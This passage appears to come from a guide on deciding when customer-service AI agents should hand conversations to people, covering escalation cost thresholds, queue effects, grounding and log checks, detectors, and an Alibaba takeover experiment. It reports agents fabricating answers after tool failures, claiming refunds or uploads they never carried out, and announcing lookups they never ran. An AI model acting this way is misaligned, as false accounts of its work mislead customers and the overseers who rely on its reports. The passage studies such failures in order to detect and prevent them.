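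On average, the lookup leaves the agent as confident as before, because two thirds of 95% plus one third of 20% is 70%. It saves money by separating the good cases from the bad ones. Shaikh treats this as a stopping problem in which the agent compares, at every step, the cost of escalating now with the expected cost of gathering more evidence. The saving depends on the lookup being cheap. If the agent has to ask Mei another question instead, the calculation should also count the patience she loses.

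### Decisions that depend on each other

The formula treats each decision separately, but errors add up over the steps of a refund. If a refund takes five independent steps and the agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right, every step passes a 75% threshold, but the chance of getting all five right is only 59%. The company should therefore apply the threshold to the probability that the whole conversation ends well.

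The chance that an agent gets every step right can't be calculated from the figures for the individual steps alone. With two steps at 90% each, the chance of getting both right is 90% if the errors always occur together and 80% if they never do. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows this formally and reports that errors at different steps were linked in recorded runs of four models. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. A company that measures calibration on opening questions could also miss it.

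Decisions about different customers can also depend on each other. Suppose the agent is 90% sure of the return period for a new product. An error costs €24, so answering costs €2.40 on average, and under the rule the agent should answer. But if fifty customers will ask the same question this month, the expected cost is €120, and one employee could settle the question for all of them in ten minutes. The agent should escalate the first such question despite the rule, and the company should add the answer to its help pages.

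### When the queue is full

So far an escalation has cost €6 at any time of day. But an escalated case also makes other customers wait. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, criticise research on learning to defer for treating a person's help as if it had a fixed price. They add a shadow price, which is the cost that one more case imposes on everyone through longer waits. If *s* is the shadow price at the current length of the queue, the threshold becomes

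1 − (c_l + *s*)/c_w

The earlier example of a single employee shows how quickly *s* can rise. A fifth case per hour raised the average wait from 20 minutes to 50, and the total wait for all customers from 80 minutes to 250, an increase of 170 minutes. The table assumes that each minute of waiting costs €0.10 in annoyance and lost sales.

| Cases per hour | Extra waiting for all customers | Shadow price | Threshold for a €24 error | Threshold for a €300 error |
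|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 8 minutes | €0.80 | 72% | 98% |
| From 3 to 4 | 50 minutes | €5 | 54% | 96% |
| From 4 to 5 | 170 minutes | €17 | 4% | 92% |

When the employee is busy, the agent should therefore keep more of the questions where a mistake would do little harm, while the threshold for questions where a mistake would be serious barely moves. A threshold of 4% means only that Mei's question doesn't justify a live conversation with an employee at that moment. It can't be taken literally, because the agent would then give Mei an answer that is almost certainly wrong. The agent can still say that it doesn't know and offer a reply by email, which an employee can write when it's quieter.

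Wang and Rachev prove that the agent should escalate less readily as the queue grows. They also consider periods when the agent becomes less reliable, for instance because the shop has changed its return policy but not its help pages. The company should then escalate more, even though this lengthens the queue, as long as the added risk outweighs the added congestion.

The paper's simulation of a content-moderation team is less convincing than its proofs. A policy that adjusted to both the queue and the agent's reliability cost 55% less than a fixed threshold. But the fixed threshold was a weak comparison because it left the five reviewers almost idle, with an average of only 0.22 tasks between them. The paper also gives the team's capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, although five reviewers at 1.2 tasks each can do only six. Nearly all of the saving came from adjusting to the queue. Adjusting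 to reliability as well cut the cost by only another 4%, but it reduced severe errors from 4.65% to 2.54%.

Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, study a company that doesn't yet know how well its chatbot handles each type of request. Their policy uses the chatbot for a type only when enough requests of that type are waiting, weighted by their importance and the chatbot's estimated success rate. They tested it only on invented data. Their model also assumes that every request the chatbot fails to solve goes to a person, so it leaves out cases where the chatbot gives a false answer and Mei believes it. A company that counted those answers as successes would switch the chatbot on too readily, and would do so when its employees had the least time to notice the mistakes.

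Another queue rule comes from Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*. They model a first-line employee who can pass difficult cases to an expert, and find that transferring customers once the waiting room is half full works almost as well as the best possible policy. This rule doesn't suit an AI agent, because the employee transfers a case to free herself for waiting customers, whereas a chatbot can talk to almost any number of customers at once. The relevant queue for a chatbot is the one for the person who takes over.

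A company can use any of these formulas to excuse understaffing. If it has too few employees, its queues are long and the shadow price is high, so an agent following the rule will guess. Wang and Rachev limit this by having the company first decide which risks it will never leave to the agent and count how many cases that makes. If its staff can't handle that many, no threshold will help, and it has to hire people or take on less work. In Spain, requests for a person also count towards this minimum, because customers keep their right to one even when the queue is long.

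*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI agents, similarly requires a company to set its escalation rule and its staffing together. It adds a test of whether help arrives in time. If Mei's parcel leaves the warehouse in 30 minutes and the queue takes 50, an employee will review her change of address too late, so *SARC* treats it as denied. That is sensible for a suspicious refund, but it sends Mei's parcel to her old address, so refusing some requests is also a harmful error.

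### Estimating the cost of an error

Labour cost is easy to estimate from working time and wages, but the error cost, c_w, is much less certain. For a wrong answer about a return period, a shop might start with the cost of correcting the mistake. If half of the affected customers come back and an employee needs twenty minutes to sort it out, the average cost is €6 per wrong answer. If one customer in ten gets a €20 voucher, that adds €2.

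The damage to trust is harder to price. In a survey of 3,566 customers that the research firm Gartner conducted in February and March 2026, only 27% said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience, as Gibson (2026), in *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience*, reports. Suppose the other 73% take their next four questions to an employee, at €6 each, instead of to the agent, at €0.50. The cost is

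0.73 × 4 × €5.50 ≈ €16

which brings the total to €24.

So two thirds of the estimate depends on survey answers. Many of the 73% might not have used the chatbot next time anyway. In the same survey, 49% said they would have been willing to use one in their latest contact with a company, but only 7% did, although some of the others may have had no chatbot to use. If the error changes the behaviour of only half as many customers, the €16 becomes €8, c_w falls to €16 and the threshold drops from 75% to about 63%. A bad experience also need not involve a false answer, since a correct refusal can annoy a customer too.

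Rare disasters raise the average cost of an error. If one error in a thousand leads to a court case or a wave of cancellations that costs €50,000, it adds €50 to that average. With c_w at €74, the threshold is 92%. A company that reviews only a few dozen errors will probably miss such cases and set its threshold too low.

A company also has to decide whose losses to count. If Moffatt had accepted Air Canada's refusal, the airline would have kept the full fare and the chatbot's error would have cost it nothing. When a company counts only its own losses, an error is cheapest if the customer never notices it or gives up. Including the customer's loss in c_w removes the incentive to tolerate such errors and prepares the company for cases in which a court makes it pay.

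The estimate of c_w doesn't have to be exact. Anywhere between €16 and €74, a well-calibrated agent should act when it is 95% sure and escalate when it is 50% sure. The exact figure matters only for conversations where the agent's confidence falls between those levels. If there are many of these, the company can narrow the range by tracing fifty known errors through its records and adding up what each one cost.

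## Signals that a conversation needs a person

The cost rule needs an estimate of how likely the agent is to be right, and the agent's own estimate is often too high. The company's software can gather other evidence by checking a reply against documents and logs before Mei Davis reads it, and by detecting over several turns that she keeps asking the same thing or has lost patience.

### Comparing the reply with its sources

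Suppose the agent writes, "Your bottle arrived on 3 May, and you have 30 days to return it." A grounding check splits this into a delivery date and a return period, then looks for each in the order record and the help pages. If either is missing, the software holds the reply. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents, also allows for figures the agent calculated from tool data, such as a $44.04 refund when the records show a price of $54.04 and a $10 return fee.

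Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how much automatic checks reduce fabricated answers, meaning wrong answers stated as fact. They deliberately made tools fail in 2,100 runs by four agents, on tasks with files, databases and web requests rather than customers. Without any check, 17.3% of the runs ended in a fabricated answer. They then added a monitor that combined ordinary code with a language model. The code sent the final answer back if none of its main values appeared in any tool output, and it recalculated totals, averages and counts. The language model checked whether the answer addressed the original question, and also watched the agent's steps once an error had appeared. With the whole monitor, fabricated answers fell to 10.8% and correct ones rose from 45.6% to 56.3%.

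The monitor gave the agent one chance to revise a rejected answer, so a false alarm did limited harm. An early version of the monitor simply asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

The monitor helped least when a tool returned only part of the data without an error message. It reduced fabricated answers only from 38.3% of those runs to 32.1%. In one run, an agent added up half the rows of a sales table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750, though every figure it used came from a tool. If a lookup returns only the first page of Mei's orders, the agent may tell her that she never bought a bottle, and the check will find nothing wrong. Each tool should report how many records exist as well as how many it returned, and give an error if it can't return them all. When Kaynar and colleagues replaced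 the partial data with a plain message that the data was unavailable, fabrication fell from 35.2% to 16.0%.

A badly designed check can be worse than no check. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a rule that withheld any answer containing a number missing from the tool output. The rule withheld 62 of GPT-4o-mini's answers. By the study's rough automatic scoring, only 24% of those were wrong, compared with 56% of the model's answers overall. This was partly because the rule treated list numbering and parts of dates as figures to verify.

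As with the false ticket note about Mei's refund, the result depends on what counts as an approved source. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support ticket with a comment in which the customer claims that an employee already agreed to a full refund. Order records and current policy pages should count as approved sources, but a customer's claims and the agent's own earlier replies should not.

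An agent may use a good source but look up the wrong thing in it. Gurram changed one detail in an agent's first tool call, such as the city or the patient number. When the altered call ran without an error, the share of wrong final answers rose from 26% to 71%. A check that compares the reply only with the tool output would probably pass many of these answers, because the agent accurately reported the wrong record.

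The software can check the tool call too. In the simulated refund desk of *trajectory-judge* (2026), a rule checker traces details such as the customer's email address back to the request or an earlier tool result. This catches an invented order number, but not the number of another of Mei's orders. It also doesn't show that a refund is allowed, and the refund tool in that test accepts requests even after the return period has ended.

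### Comparing the reply with the log

A different check catches the agent when it reports an action it didn't take. For each kind of claim, the company lists the tool call that would make it true. For example, "I have submitted your return" requires a successful tool call submitting the return for Mei's order. If the log has no such call, the software holds the reply.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) compares this approach with several others. Basu's software signs a receipt for each tool call with a key that the model can't see, then checks the reply against the receipts. The test used 1,800 invented scenarios, 1,200 of them with an inserted error.

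| Method | Errors found | False alarms on correct replies | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the reply with tool receipts | 91% | 4% | 12 milliseconds |
| Use a classifier trained on features of the reply | 68% | 10% | 50 milliseconds |
| Compare the reply's meaning with the text of the tool output | 52% | 18% | 1–2 seconds |
| Ask the model twice and compare the answers | 45% | 12% | 3–5 seconds |

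The ranking is more believable than the exact figures, because Basu designed the winning method and inserted the kinds of error it looks for. The six kinds appear equally often, so his detection rates for them should average 91%, but they average 87%. A company that runs its own tools may not need signatures, as long as the comparison uses a log that the model can't edit.

The simplest version flags any reply that reports a tool result when no tool has run. In Gurram's test on 734 runs without a tool call, 96.4% of these flags were right, but the rule found only about two thirds of the cases that a language-model judge found. The models tested were mostly older, and no human had yet checked the judge's labels. Much of the problem came from the surrounding software. When a model wrote a tool call and a final answer together, the software accepted the answer and never ran the call. A company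 that suddenly sees many false action reports should check for a similar software fault before attributing them to the model.

An agent can also keep announcing work it doesn't start. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test with simulated customers, describes a conversation in which Muse Glimmer 30B announced a lookup or a validation in seven replies in a row without calling a tool. The customer complained that he had asked about his refund several times and got nowhere. Muse Glimmer called no tool in 45.5% of its 1,452 customer-service conversations, while Qwen 3.8 27B called at least one in every conversation. A rule that flags any reply announcing a lookup without a tool call would have caught the first of the seven.

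The rule has to require a log entry for the specific action the agent claims to have taken. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* describes a coding agent that claimed to have uploaded its changes when its last logged action only displayed their status. Similarly, a log entry showing that the shop's agent looked up Mei's order is not evidence of a return.

The check also has to cover promises. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) reproduces a conversation in which a customer demanded a refund but refused to send photos. According to the model's reasoning, it could not authorise compensation without evidence, but it still wrote "I will initiate the refund process immediately". Its only logged action was to chat. A check that covers only claims about completed actions would miss this. Each promise needs a matching open task in the company's system, with a deadline.

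Sometimes the company's own instructions cause the false report. In one task of *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, the operator tells the agent to say that a refused refund is with Finance, although nobody has sent it there. Comparing the agent's message with the log would stop the false statement even when the agent is following instructions.

Some older systems keep no log that software can compare with a reply, so a company might ask a second language model to judge from the transcript whether the agent did what it claimed. Advani tested five models as judges of simulated customer-service runs and measured how well they ranked false claims of success above real successes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). No judge scored above 0.65, even with a full description of what the agent should have done. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as true.

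A simple classifier based on word patterns scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged a tenth of the conversations, it found 72% of the false claims of success, compared with 13% for the best judge, and half of its flags were right. But it transfers poorly between businesses. Moving it between airline and retail conversations lowered the score to 0.69, and restoring it to about 0.8 took 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class. Advani recommends using the classifier to choose conversations for review and checking claims directly against the records where more is at stake.

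### Repeated answers and stated confidence

If there is no document or log entry to compare with a reply, the software can ask the model the same question several times. In 2024 Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published a well-known version of this idea in *Nature*, called semantic entropy. The software collects, say, ten answers and groups those that mean the same thing, even if the wording differs. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

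H = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

If all ten answers give Mei 30 days to return the bottle, H is zero. If seven give her 30 days and three give her 60, H is about 0.61. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

The method misses an error that the model makes every time. If the input includes an outdated help page, all ten answers may repeat the outdated information. Correct answers can also differ in harmless ways, which is how Basu explains the 12% false alarms he found when he asked a model twice.

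Before the agent returns Mei's bottle, the software could generate the next tool call several times without running it, then compare the versions. Tool calls are easier to compare than sentences because they have fixed fields, such as an order number and an amount. If the versions name different items, the agent should ask Mei which one she means.

Newer methods estimate whether a whole run will succeed. Earlier results from Hathidara and from Kaddour and colleagues suggest that such estimates can help a company decide which topics need more review, but are weak evidence that a particular refund went wrong.

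Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect, since the model can give a figure with every reply, but it misses errors the model is overconfident about. Asking the model to be honest helps only a little. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never invent a value, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%. With partial data it didn't fall at all, because nothing in the agent's input showed that anything was missing. High stated confidence should therefore never cancel a flag from the log comparison.

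### What several turns can reveal

Other signals appear only as the conversation goes on, often too late to stop the first false answer, but they can shorten what follows. Published accuracy figures for them are also scarce.

One signal is a change in what the customer wants. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents in production, describes a case in which a customer named one merchant and the agent looked up an order from another. The customer corrected the agent, which acknowledged the correction, but its order card still showed the wrong order. The customer confirmed the card, and the conversation went to an employee before anyone had checked the right order.

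A grounding check might have passed the agent's statements, since they matched a real order. To catch the mistake, the software would compare the merchant or order the customer last named with the one in the agent's next tool call or order card. *CARE* also has a rule that after such a correction the agent must ask for the new order and not reuse the old result. The comparison fails if the customer never names the order or doesn't notice the wrong card. A change of subject doesn't by itself require a person, because Mei may have a second question.

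Repeated requests for clarification are easier to count. If the agent asks for Mei's order number a third time, it probably can't use the answer she gave. But counting repeats won't catch an agent that asks a different useless question each time or, like Muse Glimmer, keeps announcing a lookup. A broader rule is to count the turns since the last successful tool call or new piece of information.

A customer who disputes an answer may know something the agent doesn't. If Mei writes "your website says 60 days", the agent has a reason to do the fresh lookup that CXM recommends, but if she writes "that's unfair", she may accept that the answer is correct and simply dislike the rule. Software that treats both messages alike will either send employees many complaints about correct answers or miss some of the best evidence that an answer is wrong.

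A request for a person is the clearest signal, because the customer has said what she needs. Software can still miss indirect wording such as "is anyone actually there?" A permanent button for reaching a person avoids that problem for customers who see it, though it would not have helped Cursor's customer.

Researchers tried to predict when a person should take over long before language models answered customers. Around 2000, Marilyn Walker and colleagues at AT&T trained a program to recognise from the first exchanges that a call with an automated telephone system was going wrong. In 2021 Jiawei Liu and colleagues published *Time to Transfer*, which predicted for each turn of a shopping chat whether an employee should take over. Their scoring allowed for predictions that came slightly early or late. This work helps find conversations that have visibly broken down, but a conversation may show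 no sign of trouble when the agent gives a fluent false answer.

### Counters and fixed rules

A language model may lose track of how often a customer has asked for something, especially if the software shortens the conversation history. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial platform's agent that keeps these counts outside the model.

At each turn, a language model assigns the message to one of seven subjects and can signal that the customer may need a person. The software then searches the help articles and applies business rules to the customer's data. With these results, a language model chooses between answering, asking a clarifying question and handing over. Ordinary code updates the record of the conversation:

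M(*t* + 1) = F(M(*t*), *r*, *a*, *s*)

M(*t*) is the record so far, including the clarification and handover-request counts. The other inputs are the routing signal *r*, the chosen action *a* and the subject *s*. F is a fixed set of rules. The model can propose a handover, but the code determines whether the conditions for one are met. The code also limits how many clarifying questions the model can ask.

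Suppose the limit is two. The agent asks Mei which item she wants to return, and she writes "the bottle". Her order contains two bottles, so it asks again, and she answers "the one I bought last month", which fits both. The model might otherwise ask another question, but the counter has reached two, so the code sends the conversation to an employee.

In this design, the software resets the record when the subject changes, so that facts about one problem don't affect another. But if Mei asks for a person about her refund and then mentions her new address, the reset could erase her request. The company should keep requests for a person when it resets everything else. The design also bases handover on the state of the conversation rather than on a single keyword. That may prevent needless transfers, but where the law gives customers a right to a person, as in Spain, the first clear request has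 to be enough.

Wu and colleagues don't report separately how accurate the handovers were. After launch, reviewers judged 89.5% of 1,508 conversations with the new system correct, compared with 79.0% of 1,508 with the older search-based one. Customers reached the two systems through different entry points, and the new system differed in many ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the counters helped. The main reasons to use counters are that they are inexpensive and predictable, and that a company can test every rule.

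### Frustration and distress

Software can detect frustration by scoring each message for signs such as insults, all capitals or complaints about repetition, and can react when the score rises. A language model can do the scoring, though its scores may not match people's judgments of who is frustrated.

In *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), Atreya, Wagner and colleagues describe an agent they built for the British bank NatWest. It questions customers about suspected fraud, scams and disputed payments, then sorts their cases. A second language model checks whether customers want to end the chat or show signs of vulnerability, and if so directs them to a more suitable channel, such as a phone line to a specialist team.

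The detector's precision (the share of its flags that were right) and recall (the share of relevant cases that it found) both exceeded 90% in synthetic test scenarios. The handover tests used preset trigger phrases, and the tests of how well the agent sorted cases used about 3,000 simulated customers based on old phone transcripts. The results show that the detector recognises the expected phrases, but not how often it would miss a frightened customer who writes only "ok" and "yes".

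The same study compared yes/no ratings by bank experts with those of an automated judge. The experts and the judge agreed on 79% to 92% of ratings for matters such as factual accuracy and compliance, but on only about 60% for frustration and empathy. If half the conversations were frustrating, two raters who guessed at random would agree 50% of the time.

Frustration is also ambiguous, because Mei may be angry with the courier even when the agent's answers are correct. A high frustration score is a good reason to offer her a person, but weak evidence that the agent has made a mistake.

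### Why most flags can be false alarms

A detector's precision in a test can be much higher than in daily use, where few conversations need a person. Suppose 300 of a shop's 10,000 monthly conversations need a person. A detector that finds 90% of these and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others would flag 270 conversations that need a person and 485 that don't.

| | Needs a person | Doesn't need one | Total |
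|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 485 | 755 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,215 | 9,245 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Only 270 of the detector's 755 flags are right, a precision of 36%, and it misses 30 conversations that need a person. If half the conversations in a test needed a person, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. A company buying a detector should therefore ask what share of the test conversations needed a person. Half of the flags from Advani's classifier were right when about 7% of the conversations contained a false claim of success. If only 3% did, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 29%.

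A detector may be worth using even when most of its flags are wrong. At the earlier costs of €6 for a human contact and €24 for an error, sending all 755 flagged conversations to employees costs €4,530. If each of the 270 correct flags prevents one error, the shop avoids €6,480 in losses. But if only 100 conversations a month need a person, the detector raises 585 flags, which cost €3,510 to handle and prevent only €2,160 in losses.

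False alarms also add up when a company uses many detectors. Three independent ones with a 5% false-alarm rate each would together flag about 14% of the harmless conversations, or 1,383 a month. Adding a simple automatic check after the first detector is often better. If a fresh lookup clears 80% of that detector's 485 false alarms but also wrongly clears 10% of the real cases, employees receive 340 conversations, 243 of which need a person. The check would miss 27 real cases that the first detector caught, so it shouldn't apply to injuries, suspected fraud or requests for a person.

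### The calm customer and the confident false answer

The hardest case to detect is one where the conversation seems to go well. Suppose the shop shortened its return period from 60 days to 30 last month, but its help page still lists 60. Mei asks how long she has, and the agent, relying on that page, tells her 60 days. She thanks it and closes the chat. On day 45 she sends the bottle back, and the warehouse refuses it.

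None of the signals so far would have stopped this reply. The help page supports it, so it passes the grounding check despite being wrong. The agent hasn't claimed to have done anything, so there is no action to check against the log. If asked ten times, the model would probably answer 60 days every time, and high confidence would be justified. Mei is satisfied, has asked only once and doesn't want to talk to a person.

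The software can detect the problem only by comparing the help page with a second record. The program that processes returns must contain the real limit of 30 days, so the software can use that setting. In Basu's test, 1.3% of the claims with the highest trust rating were still wrong, mostly because the tool had returned wrong data. Checking the claims against the same tool again wouldn't have found those errors.

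The second record has to be independent of the first. A chatbot script copied from the help page will contain the same mistake, but the checkout price or the warehouse setting probably won't. The courier's tracking record can serve as a check on the shop's own order status, much as the price list could have for the typo at Who Gives A Crap.

When a company's records conflict, the software can't tell which one is right, so the question goes to a person. Meanwhile, the agent should tell Mei that the shop is checking the return period.

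A company can look for contradictions in its records before a customer asks. It can list the facts that matter most, such as return periods, fees and prices, and compare the records every night, which could have revealed Air Canada's contradiction. If both records contain the same error, the comparison won't reveal it, and the first sign may be a complaint weeks later.

### A recommended combination

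The following combination of checks covers invented policies, false reports of actions taken, wrong source documents and customers stuck in a loop, while limiting false alarms. No single check covers all four.

| Check | When it runs | What happens if it finds something | Why include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a second record | Every night for policies and prices; before a reply on which a large sum depends | An employee decides which record is right | It can find errors in approved sources |
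| Log comparison | Before any reply that reports or promises an action | The agent may correct the reply once, then an employee takes over | Customers can't see the log, and the check raises few false alarms |
| Grounding check | Before any reply about a policy or an account | The agent may correct the reply once, then an employee takes over | It can stop an invented rule such as Cursor's |
| Request for a person | On every customer message, and through a permanent button | Immediate transfer | The customer has stated the need, and the law may require it |
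| Counters for clarification and disputes | After every turn | An employee takes over after two failed clarifications, or if a fresh lookup doesn't settle a dispute | They end loops in which each reply looks harmless on its own |
| Distress and frustration detector | On every customer message | Signs of danger or vulnerability go to a specialist; frustration leads to an offer of a person | Some customers need help but don't ask for it |
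| Repeated answers and calibrated confidence | Only for questions that no record can settle | Doubtful answers go to an employee | They provide some evidence where the other checks have nothing to compare |

The limit of two clarifications is a starting point, which the company should adjust once it has counted its own false alarms.

A small shop can start with the log comparison, the button and the counters. None of them needs training data, and ordinary code can handle all three if the agent must record each action it reports or promises in a fixed form. The nightly comparison should come next, even if an employee does it by hand for the twenty most important facts. Generating repeated answers can wait, since it multiplies the cost of each reply and exposed fewer than half the errors in Basu's test.

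## Handing the conversation to a person in time

Once a check has flagged Mei Davis's conversation, an employee has to take it over while there is still time to help her. The best field evidence on such takeovers comes from Taobao, an online marketplace run by the Chinese company Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment there. The paper is from May 2026, but the experiment took place in August 2024, with an agent Alibaba had developed in May 2024. It is therefore better evidence of what happens when people take over from a struggling agent than of how often a current agent struggles.

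### The Alibaba experiment

Alibaba randomly selected 647 of the roughly 38,000 remote gig workers Taobao's customer service relied on, and assigned 302 to work with the agent and 345 without it. Nobody had the agent in the first half of August. From 15 to 31 August, it answered some of the 302 workers' chats, while the other 345 continued to answer all of theirs. The data cover 680,676 chats.

Only 5.8% of the chats were eligible for the agent, because they concerned standard problems for which Alibaba had written procedures. The agent identified the problem from the order and the chat history, asked follow-up questions and proposed a solution from the procedures. Each of its chats had a human supervisor, one of the 302 workers, who remained responsible for finishing it while handling chats of her own.

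Two monitors checked the agent's chats and escalated some to the supervisor. The intention monitor sent a technical escalation when it detected that a customer had changed their request or raised a problem outside the eligible categories. The sentiment monitor sent an emotional escalation when it detected signs of frustration or of doubt about who was answering. The supervisor could also follow a chat on a dedicated screen and step in without an escalation. Once she took over a chat, she finished it herself.

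As the paper describes them, neither monitor compared the agent's statements with Alibaba's records. In one chat the paper reproduces, a customer had paid 653 for an order but received a refund of only 598. The agent apologised, then wrote that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. A worker took over, found an unrefunded service fee and returned the rest of the money. The customer stayed calm, never scoring above 2 on a five-point scale of negative sentiment, so a monitor triggered only by anger could easily miss an error like this.

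Alibaba assigned the workers at random, so the overall comparison is sound. Eligible chats were about 15% shorter with the agent and its supervisor than with a worker alone, but customers rated them 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale. The retrial rate, measured here over seven days, rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance. The rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant when the researchers grouped the data by hour instead of by day. The paper's conclusion that the agent had little effect on retrials may therefore be slightly too favourable.

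### Results by type of escalation

To see when a takeover helped, the researchers paired 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that workers in the other group had handled alone. They matched the chats on the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's past performance, and how upset and urgent the customer's first message sounded. A worker had taken over in 65% of the agent's chats.

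| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Retrial rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | 21% longer | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | 50% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.928 |
| The supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points, possibly by chance | Down 0.524 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No measurable change | Down 0.858 |

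The paper reports that chats without an escalation were 64.6% shorter, but −0.646 is the change in the logarithm of the duration. The actual change is

e^(−0.646) − 1 ≈ −0.48

or a fall of about 48%. The other lengths in the table include the same correction.

In technical escalations, where a request went beyond what the agent could do, the worker needed more time but reached about the same quality as one who had handled the whole chat. The estimate isn't precise enough to rule out a loss of up to about 0.2 rating points.

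Emotional escalations had the worst results and have received the most attention. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, co-author Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu says the key finding is that a human rescue may fail once the customer is strongly dissatisfied. But these chats were rare, so they account for only about a fifth of the total fall in ratings when each loss is multiplied by its share of the chats. Chats that nobody took over account for about two thirds.

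Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings of those unescalated chats to the agent's communication style, because the retrial rate didn't change. That is plausible, but a customer who believed a false answer might not come back within a week either. Nearly three quarters of these chats were about payments and only 3% about after-sales problems, so they are weak evidence of how well the agent would have handled a return like Mei's.

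### What workers did after a takeover

The researchers then measured how much effort workers made after taking over, by counting messages and having a language model rate what the workers wrote. In a sample of 500 chats, the model's ratings agreed with those of two human assistants more than 90% of the time.

| After the takeover | Technical | Emotional | Supervisor's own decision |
|---|---|---|---|
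| Average time to reply | 20.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Worker's messages | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Rounds of conversation with the worker | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Worker's share of all rounds in the chat | 65% | 43% | 60% |
| Asking for information (1 to 3) | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.60 |
| Offering solutions (1 to 3) | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| Chats in which the worker took the initiative | 58% | 44% | 57% |

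Wang and colleagues conclude that workers made much less effort with frustrated customers. They suggest the cause is learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail. But they didn't ask the workers what they expected, and most of the differences are small. Workers sent about one fewer message after an escalation for frustration than after a technical one, and the difference in reply times could be due to chance. The clearest sign of lower effort is that workers took the initiative less often with frustrated customers.

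The low share of rounds is weak evidence of low effort, because the share also depends on how many rounds the agent had already handled. Dividing the workers' rounds by their share suggests the agent had gone through roughly seven rounds before an emotional escalation and three before a technical one. A worker who did the same amount in both cases would therefore have had a smaller share of the emotional chat.

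### Did late intervention cause the bad results?

The researchers think this happened because the sentiment monitor reacted too late, when customers were already angry and workers saw little hope. Supervisors who stepped in unprompted acted earlier and did better. This is not strong evidence for early intervention, because Alibaba randomised only which workers had the agent. The type and timing of an escalation depended on the customer, the monitors and the supervisor.

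The sentiment monitor selected chats that were already going badly, which biases the comparison with matched human chats. Suppose that one customer in ten becomes angry whoever answers, and that angry customers give 2 points while everyone else gives 4. The matched human chats then average 3.8. If the monitor picks out exactly the angry customers from the agent's chats, their average is 2. The comparison shows a loss of 1.8 points even though the agent did no harm. Matching on the first message doesn't solve the problem, because many customers get angry only later.

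The same selection makes the result for unescalated chats more worrying. The monitors had found no frustration in those chats and no request beyond the agent's abilities, so they should have received better ratings than the average chat with a human, but their ratings were much worse.

Supervisors may also have chosen chats that they could easily fix. The advantage of these chats over emotional escalations is clear for retrials but could be due to chance for ratings. Customers rated only 17% of all chats, so the rating estimates for the two groups rest on 418 and 446 chats, including the matched human ones. Customers in the emotional group and its matches rated 23% of their chats, compared with 15–17% in the other groups, so the angriest customers may have been the most likely to leave a rating.

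Pay is another possible reason for low effort. Workers earned a rate per chat multiplied by a quality bonus for chats that were ineligible for the agent, but their pay for eligible chats depended only on the number of chats. This rule was the same for all kinds of takeover, so it can't by itself explain why workers put less effort into helping frustrated customers. But an angry customer takes longer, and workers earned nothing extra for spending that time.

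Early intervention is still the sensible choice, because a worker who arrives after three rounds has fewer false statements to correct than one who arrives after seven. It is uncertain how much early intervention improves ratings. A company could measure this by making the sentiment monitor more sensitive in a random half of its chats and comparing the ratings of all chats in each half, whether or not a worker took them over.

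Some takeovers can happen before the customer is upset. Bain & Company's *When Bots Say No, Customers Don't Let Go* (2025) argues that customers accept a refusal from a person more readily than the same refusal from a bot. Its main evidence is an example about a disputed fee. Its satisfaction scores show only that customers are less satisfied when their problems are complex, which might also be true when people handle them. Even so, a refusal is easy to detect in advance. If the agent is about to refuse Mei's return, it can offer to transfer her to an employee in the same message, which would also give her a way to challenge a wrong refusal.

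### What the employee receives

Wang and colleagues don't report what the workers saw when they took over. In the chat about the short refund, the worker asked the customer to confirm the order number, and the customer repeated that she had paid 653. A worker who has to start by asking questions the customer has already answered will annoy the customer.

*Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes a design in which an agent predicts its own failure and gives a person the full chat, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task and the reason for the handover. Commercial products already do part of this. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the chat history and relevant variables, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. The paper notes that none of these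 examples tests whether the employee has understood the case.

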